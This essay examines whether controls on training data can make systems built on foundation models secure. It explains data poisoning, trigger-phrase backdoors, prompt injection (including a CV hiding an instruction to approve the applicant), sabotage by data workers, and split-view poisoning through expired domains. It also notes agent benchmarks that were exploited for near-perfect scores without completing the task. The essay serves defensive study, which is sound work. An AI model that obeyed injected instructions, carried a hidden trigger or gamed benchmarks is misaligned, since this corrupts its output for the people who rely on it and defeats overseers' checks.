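# Can data security make systems built on foundation models secure, and which uses should avoid them?

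## How training data shapes a foundation model, and what data security covers

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model, trained on a broad range of data, that anyone with access can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 are examples. A hospital might use such a model to summarise patient notes, while a software firm uses the same one to write code. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose the word "foundation" because the model is unfinished by itself but serves as the common basis for many specialised ones.

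Data security is the protection of data against unauthorised discovery, access, use, modification or destruction. This US intelligence community definition appears in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The practice is much older than AI, but with foundation models it also helps protect the system's behaviour, because that behaviour comes from the data.

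### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Programmers write the behaviour of ordinary software in code. If a bank's program refuses transfers above the customer's balance, a line in its code compares the transfer amount with the balance. A reviewer can find that line, test it and see who last changed it. Given enough time, the reviewer can read the whole program.

A foundation model consists of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 175 billion of them. Training sets their values. The developer's program takes a passage of text, hides a word ("I like ___ sprouts", in an example from Bommasani and colleagues), has the model predict it, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Models of the GPT type are trained the same way, except that they predict the next word instead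 of a hidden one. After enough repetitions, the model can continue text on almost any subject. It may also acquire abilities that its developers never planned. GPT-3 could take on a new task given only a description in its input, although nobody had trained it to do so or expected it. Bommasani and colleagues call such behaviour "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".

People can still review the code that trains a model, but the same code produces very different models when run on French novels and on chemistry papers, so reading it reveals little about what either model will do. Training data therefore gives attackers a route that ordinary software does not offer. The NSA warns that because models learn their decision logic from data, someone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. The damage can spread, because products that companies adapt from a flawed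 model inherit its flaws.

### Where data enters

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to train a model with 13 billion parameters. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 195 billion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute nonstop about 1,480 years. Leading commercial models use far more. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both list more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. "More than 10 trillion" is the top bracket on the European Union's form for these summaries, so the true totals may be much higher.

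Much of this material comes from people who have no dealings with the developer. Both companies use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and also run their own crawlers. OpenAI says it collected its crawled data from roughly 2018 to December 2025. Anyone who could publish or edit a web page in those years could have supplied some of it. Other text comes from commercial partners, private datasets and, in Anthropic's case, physical texts it acquired. Some comes from other AI models. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, among others, to generate training examples for GPT-5.5.

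Only the developer can inspect the whole collection, and it does so largely with automated tools. Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI mentions keyword rules, automated classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Filters like these catch what their designers thought to look for. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that it may be very difficult to detect poisoned data, which is material someone planted to change the model's behaviour, in a large training corpus.

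Outsiders can check very little about a model's training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin looked for these summaries for *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and often had difficulty finding them. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most listed Common Crawl as a source without giving the version, so nobody can look up which pages were included. The count of missing summaries in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since risen to 46. Even a published summary may not help much. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), AIAL gave Anthropic's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and noted that Common Crawl is the only individual dataset in it. OpenAI's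 *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and all its later releases, so it may be the only description of versions that did not exist when the company wrote it.

Disclosure was no better in the months before enforcement began. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) scored developers out of 100. They found that the average had dropped from 58 to 40 in a year and that training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. Part of the drop may reflect changes to the index, since the 2025 edition added indicators on data acquisition and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

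Post-training turns the pretrained model, which only continues text, into a usable product. NIST describes the sequence that OpenAI followed for InstructGPT, an early assistant. People write ideal answers to sample requests, and the developer fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on this smaller, chosen set. People also compare alternative answers and mark the better ones. The developer uses these choices to train a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

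Here the developer commissions much of the data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the system card for Claude 4 (Anthropic's published description of the model), which mentions data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. OpenAI worked with "experienced professionals" to create examples of office work, and may also train on what people type into ChatGPT, depending on their settings. These sets are small enough for staff to read, or at least to sample properly, but contributors' intentions are harder to inspect. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than they have studied tampering with the web.

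A company that builds on someone else's model may fine-tune it again on its own data, such as support tickets or medical records. However strictly it vets this data, it still cannot see the data used for pretraining.

A model can keep receiving data after training ends. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. In an example from NIST, a user asks a financial assistant for a company's net income in the first quarter of 2020, the program fetches the earnings announcement, and the model answers from it. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, but it can completely change the answer. The organisation that runs the system chooses the collection and can check it if it contains only the organisation's own files. If the program searches the open web or an inbox, strangers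 can write the documents, and nobody vets them beforehand.

The last point of entry is the prompt, the text that the model processes. A prompt combines the application developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents. In an agent, where the model acts through software tools such as a web browser, it also includes the results of earlier actions. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. In one example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and an applicant hides a line in a CV instructing the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. The model may comply. The recruiter's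 software assembles each prompt at the moment of use, so no person reviews it in advance, although the operator can log it and look afterwards.

Some prompts become training data for later models. Anthropic, for example, trains on chats and coding sessions from users who allow it.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists traditionally divide their subject into these properties, and *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) applies the same division to foundation models.

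Confidentiality means that unauthorised people cannot access the information. The threat peculiar to models is training data extraction, in which an attacker queries a model and recovers training text or images from its answers. Encrypting the stored dataset does not prevent this, because the attacker never touches the dataset. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe data and model as a closed loop, in which bad data can corrupt a model and a model can expose its data. One kind of attack may also assist the other, since in experiments they cite, poisoning made it easier for an attacker to work out whether a particular record was in the training set.

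Integrity means that nobody alters the information without authorisation. Data poisoning attacks integrity during training, and prompt injection attacks it during use. In prompt injection, a model follows an instruction in text that it should only process as data. Poisoning changes the model's parameters, so its effect persists in every copy of the model, whereas an injected instruction works only while it remains in the input.

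NSA's guidance uses "integrity" for two different things: whether data deserves trust given where it came from, and whether anyone has changed it on the way. A cryptographic hash, a short code that comes out differently if the file changes, can show whether a file has changed on the way. It can't detect that a web page was written to mislead a model, because the page arrives exactly as its author intended. NSA nevertheless expects a successful data strategy to ensure that data is free of malicious content at every point in a system's life. That standard is demanding for a company's own records, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that they had met it for 10 trillion tokens from the web.

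Availability means that the intended users can reach the system promptly. An attacker can threaten it by sending inputs that take the model unusually long to process, or by poisoning its training data. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger phrase in training documents, and their models produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in the input.

A single threat can affect more than one security property. NIST lists indirect prompt injection (the kind in the CV example, where the attacker has no direct access to the system) under availability, integrity and privacy, since someone who can slip instructions to a model might use them to stall it, falsify its output or make it send out private files. NIST also recognises misuse as a separate attacker goal, which means getting round restrictions that the system's owner has placed on it, such as a refusal to help with something harmful.

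### Security is a different claim from reliability

A secure system resists an adversary, while a reliable one gives right answers when there is no adversary. Suppose a model summarises a patient's record and leaves out an allergy. This is a reliability failure if the model simply erred, and a security failure if someone planted text in the record instructing the model to omit the allergy. The patient may come to the same harm either way, but different evidence would have warned of each failure.

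Testers can measure a model's reliability by running it on a representative sample of records and counting the mistakes. If it makes one mistake in ten thousand records, a hospital can compare that rate with the rate for its own staff. The rate is much less informative when somebody is trying to cause mistakes, because an attacker can search for an input that makes the model fail and use it repeatedly. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is an extreme case. Souly and colleagues note that typical evaluations can miss backdoors, since the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

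Protection from tampering does not make a model accurate, either. NIST's taxonomy excludes inaccuracy that no attacker caused. NSA's scope is wider and includes data drift, a gradual change in the data a system meets in use compared with the data it learned from, which can happen without an attacker. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) object to the military use of commercial foundation models because they are both vulnerable to tampering and inaccurate, but treat these as separate problems. Armed forces might build their own models because nobody can adequately trace the data and labour behind commercial ones, but the three argue that these models would still suffer from the inaccuracies of neural networks.

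### The questions in dispute

Can controls on data make a system built on a foundation model secure? And which uses should avoid such systems, whatever the controls?

Khlaaf and colleagues regard training data as the underlying specification of a model's behaviour. Because nobody can trace that data properly, they conclude that it may be impossible to guarantee the level of security that military use requires. NSA and its partner agencies think organisations can control data well enough if they verify its sources and protect it from collection through to use. David C, whose own centre co-wrote the NSA guidance, assumes that an attacker can confuse the model. He would have designers use ordinary software to limit what the model can do, and look for another tool where the remaining risk is too great.

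## The case that training data puts security out of reach

Khlaaf and colleagues wrote *Mind the Gap* about military intelligence and targeting, but most of its security argument would apply equally to a power station or an operating theatre. The steps appear in different parts of the paper. In order, they are:

1. Training data determines how a foundation model behaves, so the data is the model's real specification.
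2. Nobody can trace the web data in a commercial foundation model, or the human labour behind it, back to its sources.
3. Fine-tuning and guardrails sit on top of what the model has already learned, and attackers can bypass them.
4. Military and other safety-critical systems require traceability, because without it nobody can guarantee that every stage of development is free of tampering.

The three researchers hedge their conclusion. They write that it "may be impossible to guarantee the security of these systems" at the level that military deployment needs, and that installing the models may create risks for the surrounding infrastructure out of proportion to any benefit. Because their claim is about a guarantee, it allows that a model nobody can certify might never be attacked, and it doesn't cover uses that need no guarantee, such as drafting a newsletter. For the same reason, showing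 that attacks are difficult or expensive doesn't refute the claim, although it might be grounds for asking whether every high-stakes use needs a guarantee.

### Data as a specification

Khlaaf and colleagues argue by elimination that data is important. They ask what a government could usefully control if it wanted to stop military AI from spreading. The basic designs of neural networks date from the 1960s to the 1980s, and the software and chips are familiar kinds that regulators already know how to review. They argue that an AI system is distinctive because of what it learns from its training data.

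Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, makes a similar point. He co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a think tank in Virginia. He explained in Decipher's *Q&A* that programmers write the "how" of a task, while machine learning developers train a model on a huge pile of "what", meaning examples of one thing following another.

"Specification" is nevertheless too strong a word for training data. In engineering, a specification sets out what a system should do, so a tester can check the system against it. The one for a car's brakes might give a maximum stopping distance at a certain speed. A scrape of the web contains both good and bad medical advice, and doesn't mark which a model should repeat. The data also doesn't fully determine how a model behaves, since two developers could start from the same collection and produce quite different models by post-training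 them differently. When the interviewer Rik Farrow suggested to McGraw that labelling the sources of data wouldn't help, McGraw partly disagreed. He said labels would give some idea of what the machine had become, but wouldn't explain how it works.

The security argument can rest on the weaker premise that someone who changes the data can change the model's behaviour, and that the change may be hard to see in the finished model. Dropping the claim that data is a specification also weakens the case for data controls. If that claim were true, a developer who had secured every document would know what the model would do. Since it isn't, secure data would rule out only one cause of bad behaviour.

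*Mind the Gap* also makes a side claim that neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution", meaning tasks unlike their training examples. This is hard to reconcile with a result from May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The training data can't have contained the disproof, because nobody had found one. Someone could reply that the model only recombined published techniques, but if that counts as staying inside the data distribution, the claim rules out very little. The security argument doesn't need the claim. If a model can do things that none of its training documents show, inspecting those documents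 is, if anything, a weaker way to check that the model is secure.

### Who can trace the data

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that developers need to trace the people behind a model as much as the documents. They focus on the workers who create, curate and score training material, any of whom an adversary might recruit, whereas debates about human control of military AI usually concern the person who approves a decision at the end. A hostile worker could manipulate the order of the training examples, or give good answers low scores during reinforcement learning, so that the finished model performs badly in general or only on a chosen subject. A careless worker could do some of the same damage by accident, and a developer who doesn't know who did the scoring can't rule out sabotage or carelessness.

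A customer knows even less, because the supplier has already made many of the important decisions. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (BIML, January 2024) catalogues these decisions. In an architectural risk analysis, engineers examine each part of a system's design and ask what could go wrong, without waiting for an attack. BIML found 81 risks in language models, after finding 78 in machine learning in general in 2020.

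The general analysis divided machine learning into nine components. When the team adapted it to language models, McGraw told Decipher, four of the nine were inside the supplier's black box. The supplier chooses the training set, how to divide it, and what analysis will show that training is finished. BIML assigned 23 of the 81 risks to this black box. A company that rents the model accepts the supplier's decisions on all 23. According to BIML's press release, *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), these companies often don't know that the risks exist.

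Recursive pollution is the first of the ten risks that BIML ranked as most important. Models produce errors, people put them on the web, and the next developer scrapes them up as training data. McGraw compares this to the howl from a guitar held too close to its amplifier. It can happen without an attacker, so it is primarily a reliability problem, but it also matters for security because planted material is presumably harder to spot among many accidental errors. Another of the ten risks is data debt, the poison, garbage and nonsense in huge datasets that is difficult or impossible to remove.

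BIML's totals show how many distinct things its analysts thought could go wrong, not how much danger each one poses, so 23 out of 81 does not mean that 28% of the danger lies with the supplier. The analysis is more useful for showing who makes which decisions.

BIML also draws a milder conclusion than Khlaaf and colleagues. "We are not anti-machine learning," McGraw says in Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024). He wants governments to make suppliers disclose what went into their models, as food companies list ingredients. In its analysis, BIML offers regulators a suggestion for each of the 23 risks and calls it "folly" to control how people use language models without controlling their design. On this view, keeping foundation models out of hospitals and power stations would not solve the main problem, which is the models' design.

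Disclosure is also the start of the best reply to the premise that nobody can trace the data. Developers could tell outsiders some of what they can't trace themselves. A company could name the version of Common Crawl it used, keep records of which contractor scored which answers, and let an auditor see those records. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) finds that many risks to AI data are the ordinary risks of holding any data, and that existing access controls, continuous monitoring and encryption could reduce them. It also finds some risks that existing practice doesn't adequately cover. Web text probably carries such risks, since a good record will give a page's address and the date of collection but will rarely establish who wrote it or why.

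A developer could avoid text written by strangers by training only on material from known sources. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) roughly estimates how much text that would leave. The English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and the world's books have about 10 trillion, assuming 100 million titles of 100,000 words each. A billion people who each write 300 words a day on their devices produce about 1,000 trillion words in a decade, a hundred times as much as all the books. Developers have drawn on this larger supply. Half of the training data for Google's Pathways Language Model was social media conversation and 27% was web pages, compared with 13% for books and 4% for Wikipedia.

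The same figures also offer some support for the other side. All the world's books, at ten trillion words, would come to roughly 13 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 10 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic report as a minimum. No developer could easily obtain every book, though, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that books aren't automatically safe, because many contain propaganda or outdated medicine. McGraw told Farrow that a narrow collection such as all of Virginia's case law is a "data puddle", much too small to train such a model, and that nobody knows how small a collection could be before the model stops being useful. The premise is therefore true of the models that companies sell now, but whether it has to be true of every capable model is an open question.

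### Fine-tuning and guardrails

Before customers receive a model, developers post-train it and add guardrails, such as standing instructions and filters on its inputs and outputs. The origins of the training data would matter much less if these measures reliably blocked bad behaviour, but Khlaaf and colleagues think these measures are unreliable. They cite research in which the same attacks worked on many different models, and infer that any fine-tuning or guardrail added for accuracy or security "could be bypassed".

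Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, explain why the weakness is hard to remove. Training on human preferences adapts a model to following instructions. To guarantee safety, it would also have to remove every unsafe capability the model picked up in pretraining. They see several obstacles to this. The people who compare answers are sometimes inconsistent or confused, and the reward model may learn the wrong pattern from their choices. The main obstacle is that nobody can list every harmful thing such a general system might do.

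Developers therefore test the result and fix the faults they find. Spelda and Stritecky apply an argument about ordinary software to this testing. Each yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of routes through it, so a program with 30 independent decisions can have more than a billion. Testers run some of the routes, and if they find no faults, they predict that the rest have none either. A language model accepts any text, so testers leave far more untested. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that 15% of the searches Google receives each day have never been made before, so testers can't even list the questions that honest users will ask.

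Small changes in wording can matter too. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe an experiment in which YouTube searches for "Climate Change" returned scientific videos, while searches for "Climate Manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones. An auditor who tried only the first search would have found no problem. Testers of language models face the same difficulty.

McGraw's practical conclusion, he told Farrow, is that "you cannot pen test your way to security." In penetration testing, a practice from his own field, companies hire experts to break into their systems. Two years later his institute, BIML, repeated the point in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), which holds that no benchmark measures whether a model is secure. It cites UC Berkeley research on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents, all of which could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task.

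Guardrails can still be useful. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge evidence that classifiers, separate models that screen inputs and outputs, make a language model harder to subvert, and an attacker with a limited budget may then go elsewhere. Daryan Dehghanpisheh, president of the security firm Protect AI, told Dark Reading that most attackers already have easier options, such as impersonating someone to deceive a company's machine-learning engineers. This is more reassuring for a business mainly worried about fraud than for a military user, because a foreign intelligence service has the resources to keep trying.

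Many of these attacks need no tampered data. The attacker writes a prompt that gets round the model's training, and the prompt might work even if every training document was genuine. That weakens the case for blaming the data, but it also means that perfect control of the data would not be enough to stop them. The evidence also concerns only protections that depend on the model's own behaviour or on screening text. If a hospital's software gives the model no way to change a prescription, no prompt will enable it to change one.

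### Whether high-stakes uses need traceability

Khlaaf and colleagues define traceability as tracking and documenting all artifacts throughout development and manufacturing. They describe it as an existing core requirement of military and safety-critical systems, and recommend that governments impose it on any AI in those systems. They also recommend that governments assess whether they can develop military models without building on commercial ones. These proposals would make little sense if nobody could control the data, so the argument is best read as one against commercial foundation models and the way companies now build them. A military model with full records would avoid the problem of unknown sources, but it could still leak its training data to an adversary who could observe its answers.

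The requirement for traceability is open to question. Engineers ask for it because it helps them show that a system is fit for use, and other evidence could conceivably do the same. Hospitals rely on examinations, supervised practice and a licence that the authorities can withdraw, without tracing what their surgeons read as students. Perhaps similar evidence could justify trusting a model.

The comparison with surgeons is of limited help. Examiners know from long experience how surgeons who pass an exam go on to behave, and have little reason to suspect that a candidate will operate normally only until he hears a particular phrase. A backdoored model behaves normally until it receives its trigger. A record of good performance is therefore weaker evidence for a system that somebody may be attacking than for a surgeon, and the demand to know where the system came from is harder to dismiss.

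Knowing where the training data came from would not be enough to make a model secure, though. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory examined the documents developers use to record provenance, including model cards, datasheets and software bills of materials, which list a program's components. They concluded that these documents have improved the reporting of provenance but rarely provide verifiable evidence that a model is secure. A developer could therefore comply fully with a traceability rule and still deliver an insecure model. In 2026, BIML likewise expected real progress from cleaning up training data and from good assurance processes, but no final number that certifies a model as secure.

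### A mathematical limit on averaging

Khlaaf and colleagues argue from engineering practice. El-Mhamdi and colleagues try to prove that no one can secure a large model against malicious contributors without a significant loss of accuracy. Their paper, revised in 2023, is also the source of the word counts above, and *Mind the Gap* cites it in its discussion of attacks.

The proof relies on the averaging involved in training. Each piece of text produces a gradient, a list of numbers giving the adjustment it calls for in each parameter. The developer's program averages the gradients from many pieces of text and adjusts the model accordingly, so everyone who wrote some of the text has a small influence on the adjustment. El-Mhamdi and colleagues infer that secure training is at least as hard as finding a trustworthy average when some contributors are malicious. Several of them had already proved,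 in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2020), that learning jointly from the data of many parties, some of them hostile, is equivalent to a form of agreement on an average.

When honest contributors agree with one another, a malicious minority is easy to resist. If almost everyone labels a certain photograph "cat", the few who label it "dog" stand out. Researchers have proved that training can withstand poisoning if most contributors are honest and each supplies plenty of data of the same kind. But when the data is language, honest contributors differ from one another. They complete "my name is" with different names and disagree about the greatest tennis player of all time, so text that looks unlike everyone else's may come from an attacker or from an honest person.

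Suppose ten people each send a developer one number. Nine send −1 and the tenth sends +1. The developer knows that exactly one of the ten is malicious, but not which one, and wants the average of the nine honest numbers.

If the tenth person is malicious, the honest people's numbers are nine copies of −1, and the correct average is −1. If the first person is malicious, the honest people's numbers are eight copies of −1 and one +1, and the correct average is −7/9. The developer sees the same ten numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule for combining them must give the same answer in both. Because the two correct averages are 2/9 apart, that answer must be off by at least 1/9 in one of the cases.

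The table compares three rules the developer might try.

| Rule | Answer | Error if the tenth person is malicious | Error if the first person is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all ten numbers | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Drop the highest and the lowest, average the rest | −1.00 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Take the midpoint of the two correct averages | −0.89 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Dropping the extremes works perfectly when the outlier is malicious and worst when it is honest. The midpoint has the smallest possible worst-case error, 1/9.

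The general theorem replaces the ten people with N contributors, of whom f are malicious, and the single numbers with vectors of length at most Δ. The proof places N − f of the vectors at one point and the other f at the opposite point, each at distance Δ from the centre. The same reasoning then shows that for any rule there is a case in which

error ≥ Δ × f / (N − f)

Here f / (N − f) is the number of malicious contributors for each honest one, and Δ limits how far apart the contributions can be. With ten contributors, one of them malicious, and Δ equal to 1, the formula gives the 1/9 of the example. The published theorem is slightly weaker. It says that no rule can guarantee a squared error of at most half the square of this quantity, and a footnote explains that the half can be brought as close to 1 as one likes. If all contributions had to be nearly alike, Δ would be small and so would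 the unavoidable error. (The paper also has a separate theorem about privacy.)

### How much damage the theorem implies

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a model with a trillion parameters. They write that if one contributor in a thousand is malicious, nobody can reduce the squared distance between the estimated average and the true one to less than a million.

The million in the example is a squared error, and it is small relative to the contributions themselves. The example rests on the assumption that a contribution's length grows with the square root of the number of parameters, as it would if each of its trillion entries had a typical size of 1. Its squared length is then about a trillion and its length about a million. The unavoidable error is a 999th of that length, or about 1,000, which gives a squared error of about a million but shifts a vector of that length by only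 0.1%.

This comparison does not depend on the number of parameters. The same calculation for a model with a thousand parameters also gives 0.1%, because the error and the vectors shrink in proportion. When the error is measured relative to the contributions, this theorem does not support El-Mhamdi and colleagues' view that the size of modern models is a main reason for their vulnerability.

A shift of 0.1% could still matter. Honest gradients point in many directions and partly cancel, so their average can be much smaller than any one of them, and a shift that is tiny compared with a single gradient may be large compared with the average. Training also repeats the averaging many times, so a steady push in one direction might build up, or later steps might correct it. The theorem covers only one average, so it doesn't establish which would happen, or how a shifted average would affect the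 model's answers. A carefully aimed shift of this size might do real harm, though some others would presumably make no practical difference.

The theorem also describes a worst case. Its proof puts every contribution at one of two opposite points, and real text is not arranged like that. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) called established lower bounds for varied data "essentially vacuous" and found that they fitted experiments badly. Three of these researchers also worked on the 2022 paper. They criticized bounds that assume a fixed limit, such as the radius Δ, on how much honest gradients can differ, whatever the current state of the model. They showed that this assumption can fail even in least-squares regression, the standard method for fitting a line to points. They also trained a regression model with seven honest contributors, each with a single,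 distinct data point, and three malicious ones. Existing theory couldn't explain why a robust method still learned the task under four well-known attacks.

They then let the differences between honest gradients grow with the size of the average gradient, at a rate they call B. The new bound fits the experiments better, which is good news for defenders when few contributors are malicious. But it also lowers the breakdown point, the share of malicious contributors at which no method can guarantee anything, from one half in the older theory to 1/(2 + B²). That is one third when B is 1 and one sixth when B is 2.

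Another objection is that an attacker who can only publish text can't submit an arbitrary vector, and can influence training only through gradients that some actual text would produce. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a broad class of learning problems, the limit remains even if attackers can only alter data. The trained model's excess error is still at least proportional to the malicious share of contributors multiplied by a measure of how much the honest ones differ.

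The same paper also shows that a training method that trims extreme values before averaging can keep the error down to about this level, as long as fewer than half of the contributors are malicious. The damage therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one, and the upper limit may be quite low if one contributor in a thousand is malicious. "Impossible safety" is a harsh description of that situation. However, the guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including that training can't get stuck at a false minimum, and it would be rash to assume that a foundation model satisfies them.

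The floor and the ceiling both concern a model's average error over all its data, so they apply to an attacker who wants to make the model worse in general. A backdoor leaves ordinary performance unchanged, so a small average error is no evidence against one. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as the training set grows. In the formula, the error caused by a fixed number of malicious contributors shrinks towards zero as honest contributors are added. A larger training set can therefore reduce the average error without making the model much safer against a fixed number of poisoned documents.

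The theorem establishes that no calculation on the contributions alone can always separate a malicious contributor from an unusual one. Information from outside the contributions can help. If the developer in the example could verify that the tenth person was honest, the malicious one would have to be among the nine who sent −1. The correct average would then be −7/9 whichever of them it was, and the unavoidable error would disappear. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore call for better ways to certify data providers, ideally with a unique digital identity for every person. Such an identity wouldn't make its owner honest, but it would stop one person from posing as many. Fake accounts are common, and Facebook removed 6 billion of them in 2019. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also call for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment of large models.

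## The case for controlling data from collection to use

A moratorium would not help an organisation that already depends on a foundation model. The NSA and its partner agencies wrote *AI Data Security* for such organisations, including US federal agencies, defence contractors and the owners of critical infrastructure. The agencies advise them to protect the data for as long as the system exists, mostly with measures already used for payrolls and medical records, and do not advise them to keep AI out of important systems.

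### What the agencies recommend

The agencies use the six stages in NIST's framework for managing AI risk: plan and design, collect and process data, build and use the model, verify and validate, deploy and use, operate and monitor. A hospital that wanted a model to summarise patient records would first work out who might tamper with the records and how. It would check and encrypt the data it collected, protect the computers used to train or adapt the model, and attack the model to find weaknesses. After release, it would restrict access to the system and watch for breaches. If doctors' corrections later went into training, the hospital would have to verify the model again, because the agencies hold feedback to the same standard as the original data.

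The agencies discuss three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. The supply chain covers data from other people, which may be false or malicious when it arrives, or which someone may alter later. Maliciously modified data mainly means poisoning, though the agencies also include accidents such as duplicates and missing metadata. To counter poisoning, they suggest using software to find statistically unusual examples and having several different models vote on each answer, so that an attacker would have to corrupt most of them. Voting helps less if all the models learned from the same web pages. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but this looks doubtful given Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the training set.

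Drift can begin with a change as small as a supplier switching from miles to kilometres. According to NSA, gradual changes in a system's performance suggest drift, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. This rule should catch crude attacks, but it would miss a backdoor that nobody had yet triggered, and an attacker who knew the rule could evade it by working slowly.

The agencies list ten practices. Five are ordinary computer security: trusted computing infrastructure, access controls, encryption, secure storage and secure deletion. Under access controls, they add that a system's output should normally have the same classification as its input, so a summary of a secret file stays secret. Three other practices, which concern integrity, are using reliable sources and tracking provenance, hashes, and digital signatures. The last two are privacy-preserving techniques and regular risk assessments.

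NIST is working on more specific instructions. Its publication SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for information systems, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. In its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST plans overlays for assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project's name included "AI" until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order. NIST had hoped to issue a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026 the project's page offered only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026). Organisations that use foundation models must still work out which of the catalogue's controls apply.

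### How hashes, signatures and provenance records work

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, in this case 256 bits. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a hospital records the hash of a dataset on Monday and gets the same number on Friday, it can be confident that the data hasn't changed.

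An intruder who replaces both the dataset and the hash stored beside it can still defeat this check. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Her software hashes the file and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, but only the holder of the private key can produce one that does. The NSA recommends that organisations sign the original version of their data, and that whoever makes a later change signs the new version.

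A provenance record lists where each item came from and what has happened to it since. The agencies recommend an append-only ledger, where staff can add entries but can't alter old ones. In a common design, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who rewrites an old entry breaks every link that follows. A developer who crops an image stores the cropped copy as a new entry and notes the change. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and stops the run if the check fails. If someone later finds poisoned data, the ledger helps the developer identify its source and the models trained on it.

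Like hashes, signatures and provenance records do not show that a document is true or harmless. For example, a valid signature on a false medical article proves only who signed it.

### Two cheap attacks on web data

Many public training sets consist almost entirely of links to data stored elsewhere. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with a caption for each. Anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that some of the addresses will have changed hands by then. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. They called this attack split-view poisoning because the downloader gets a different picture from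 the one the maintainer saw.

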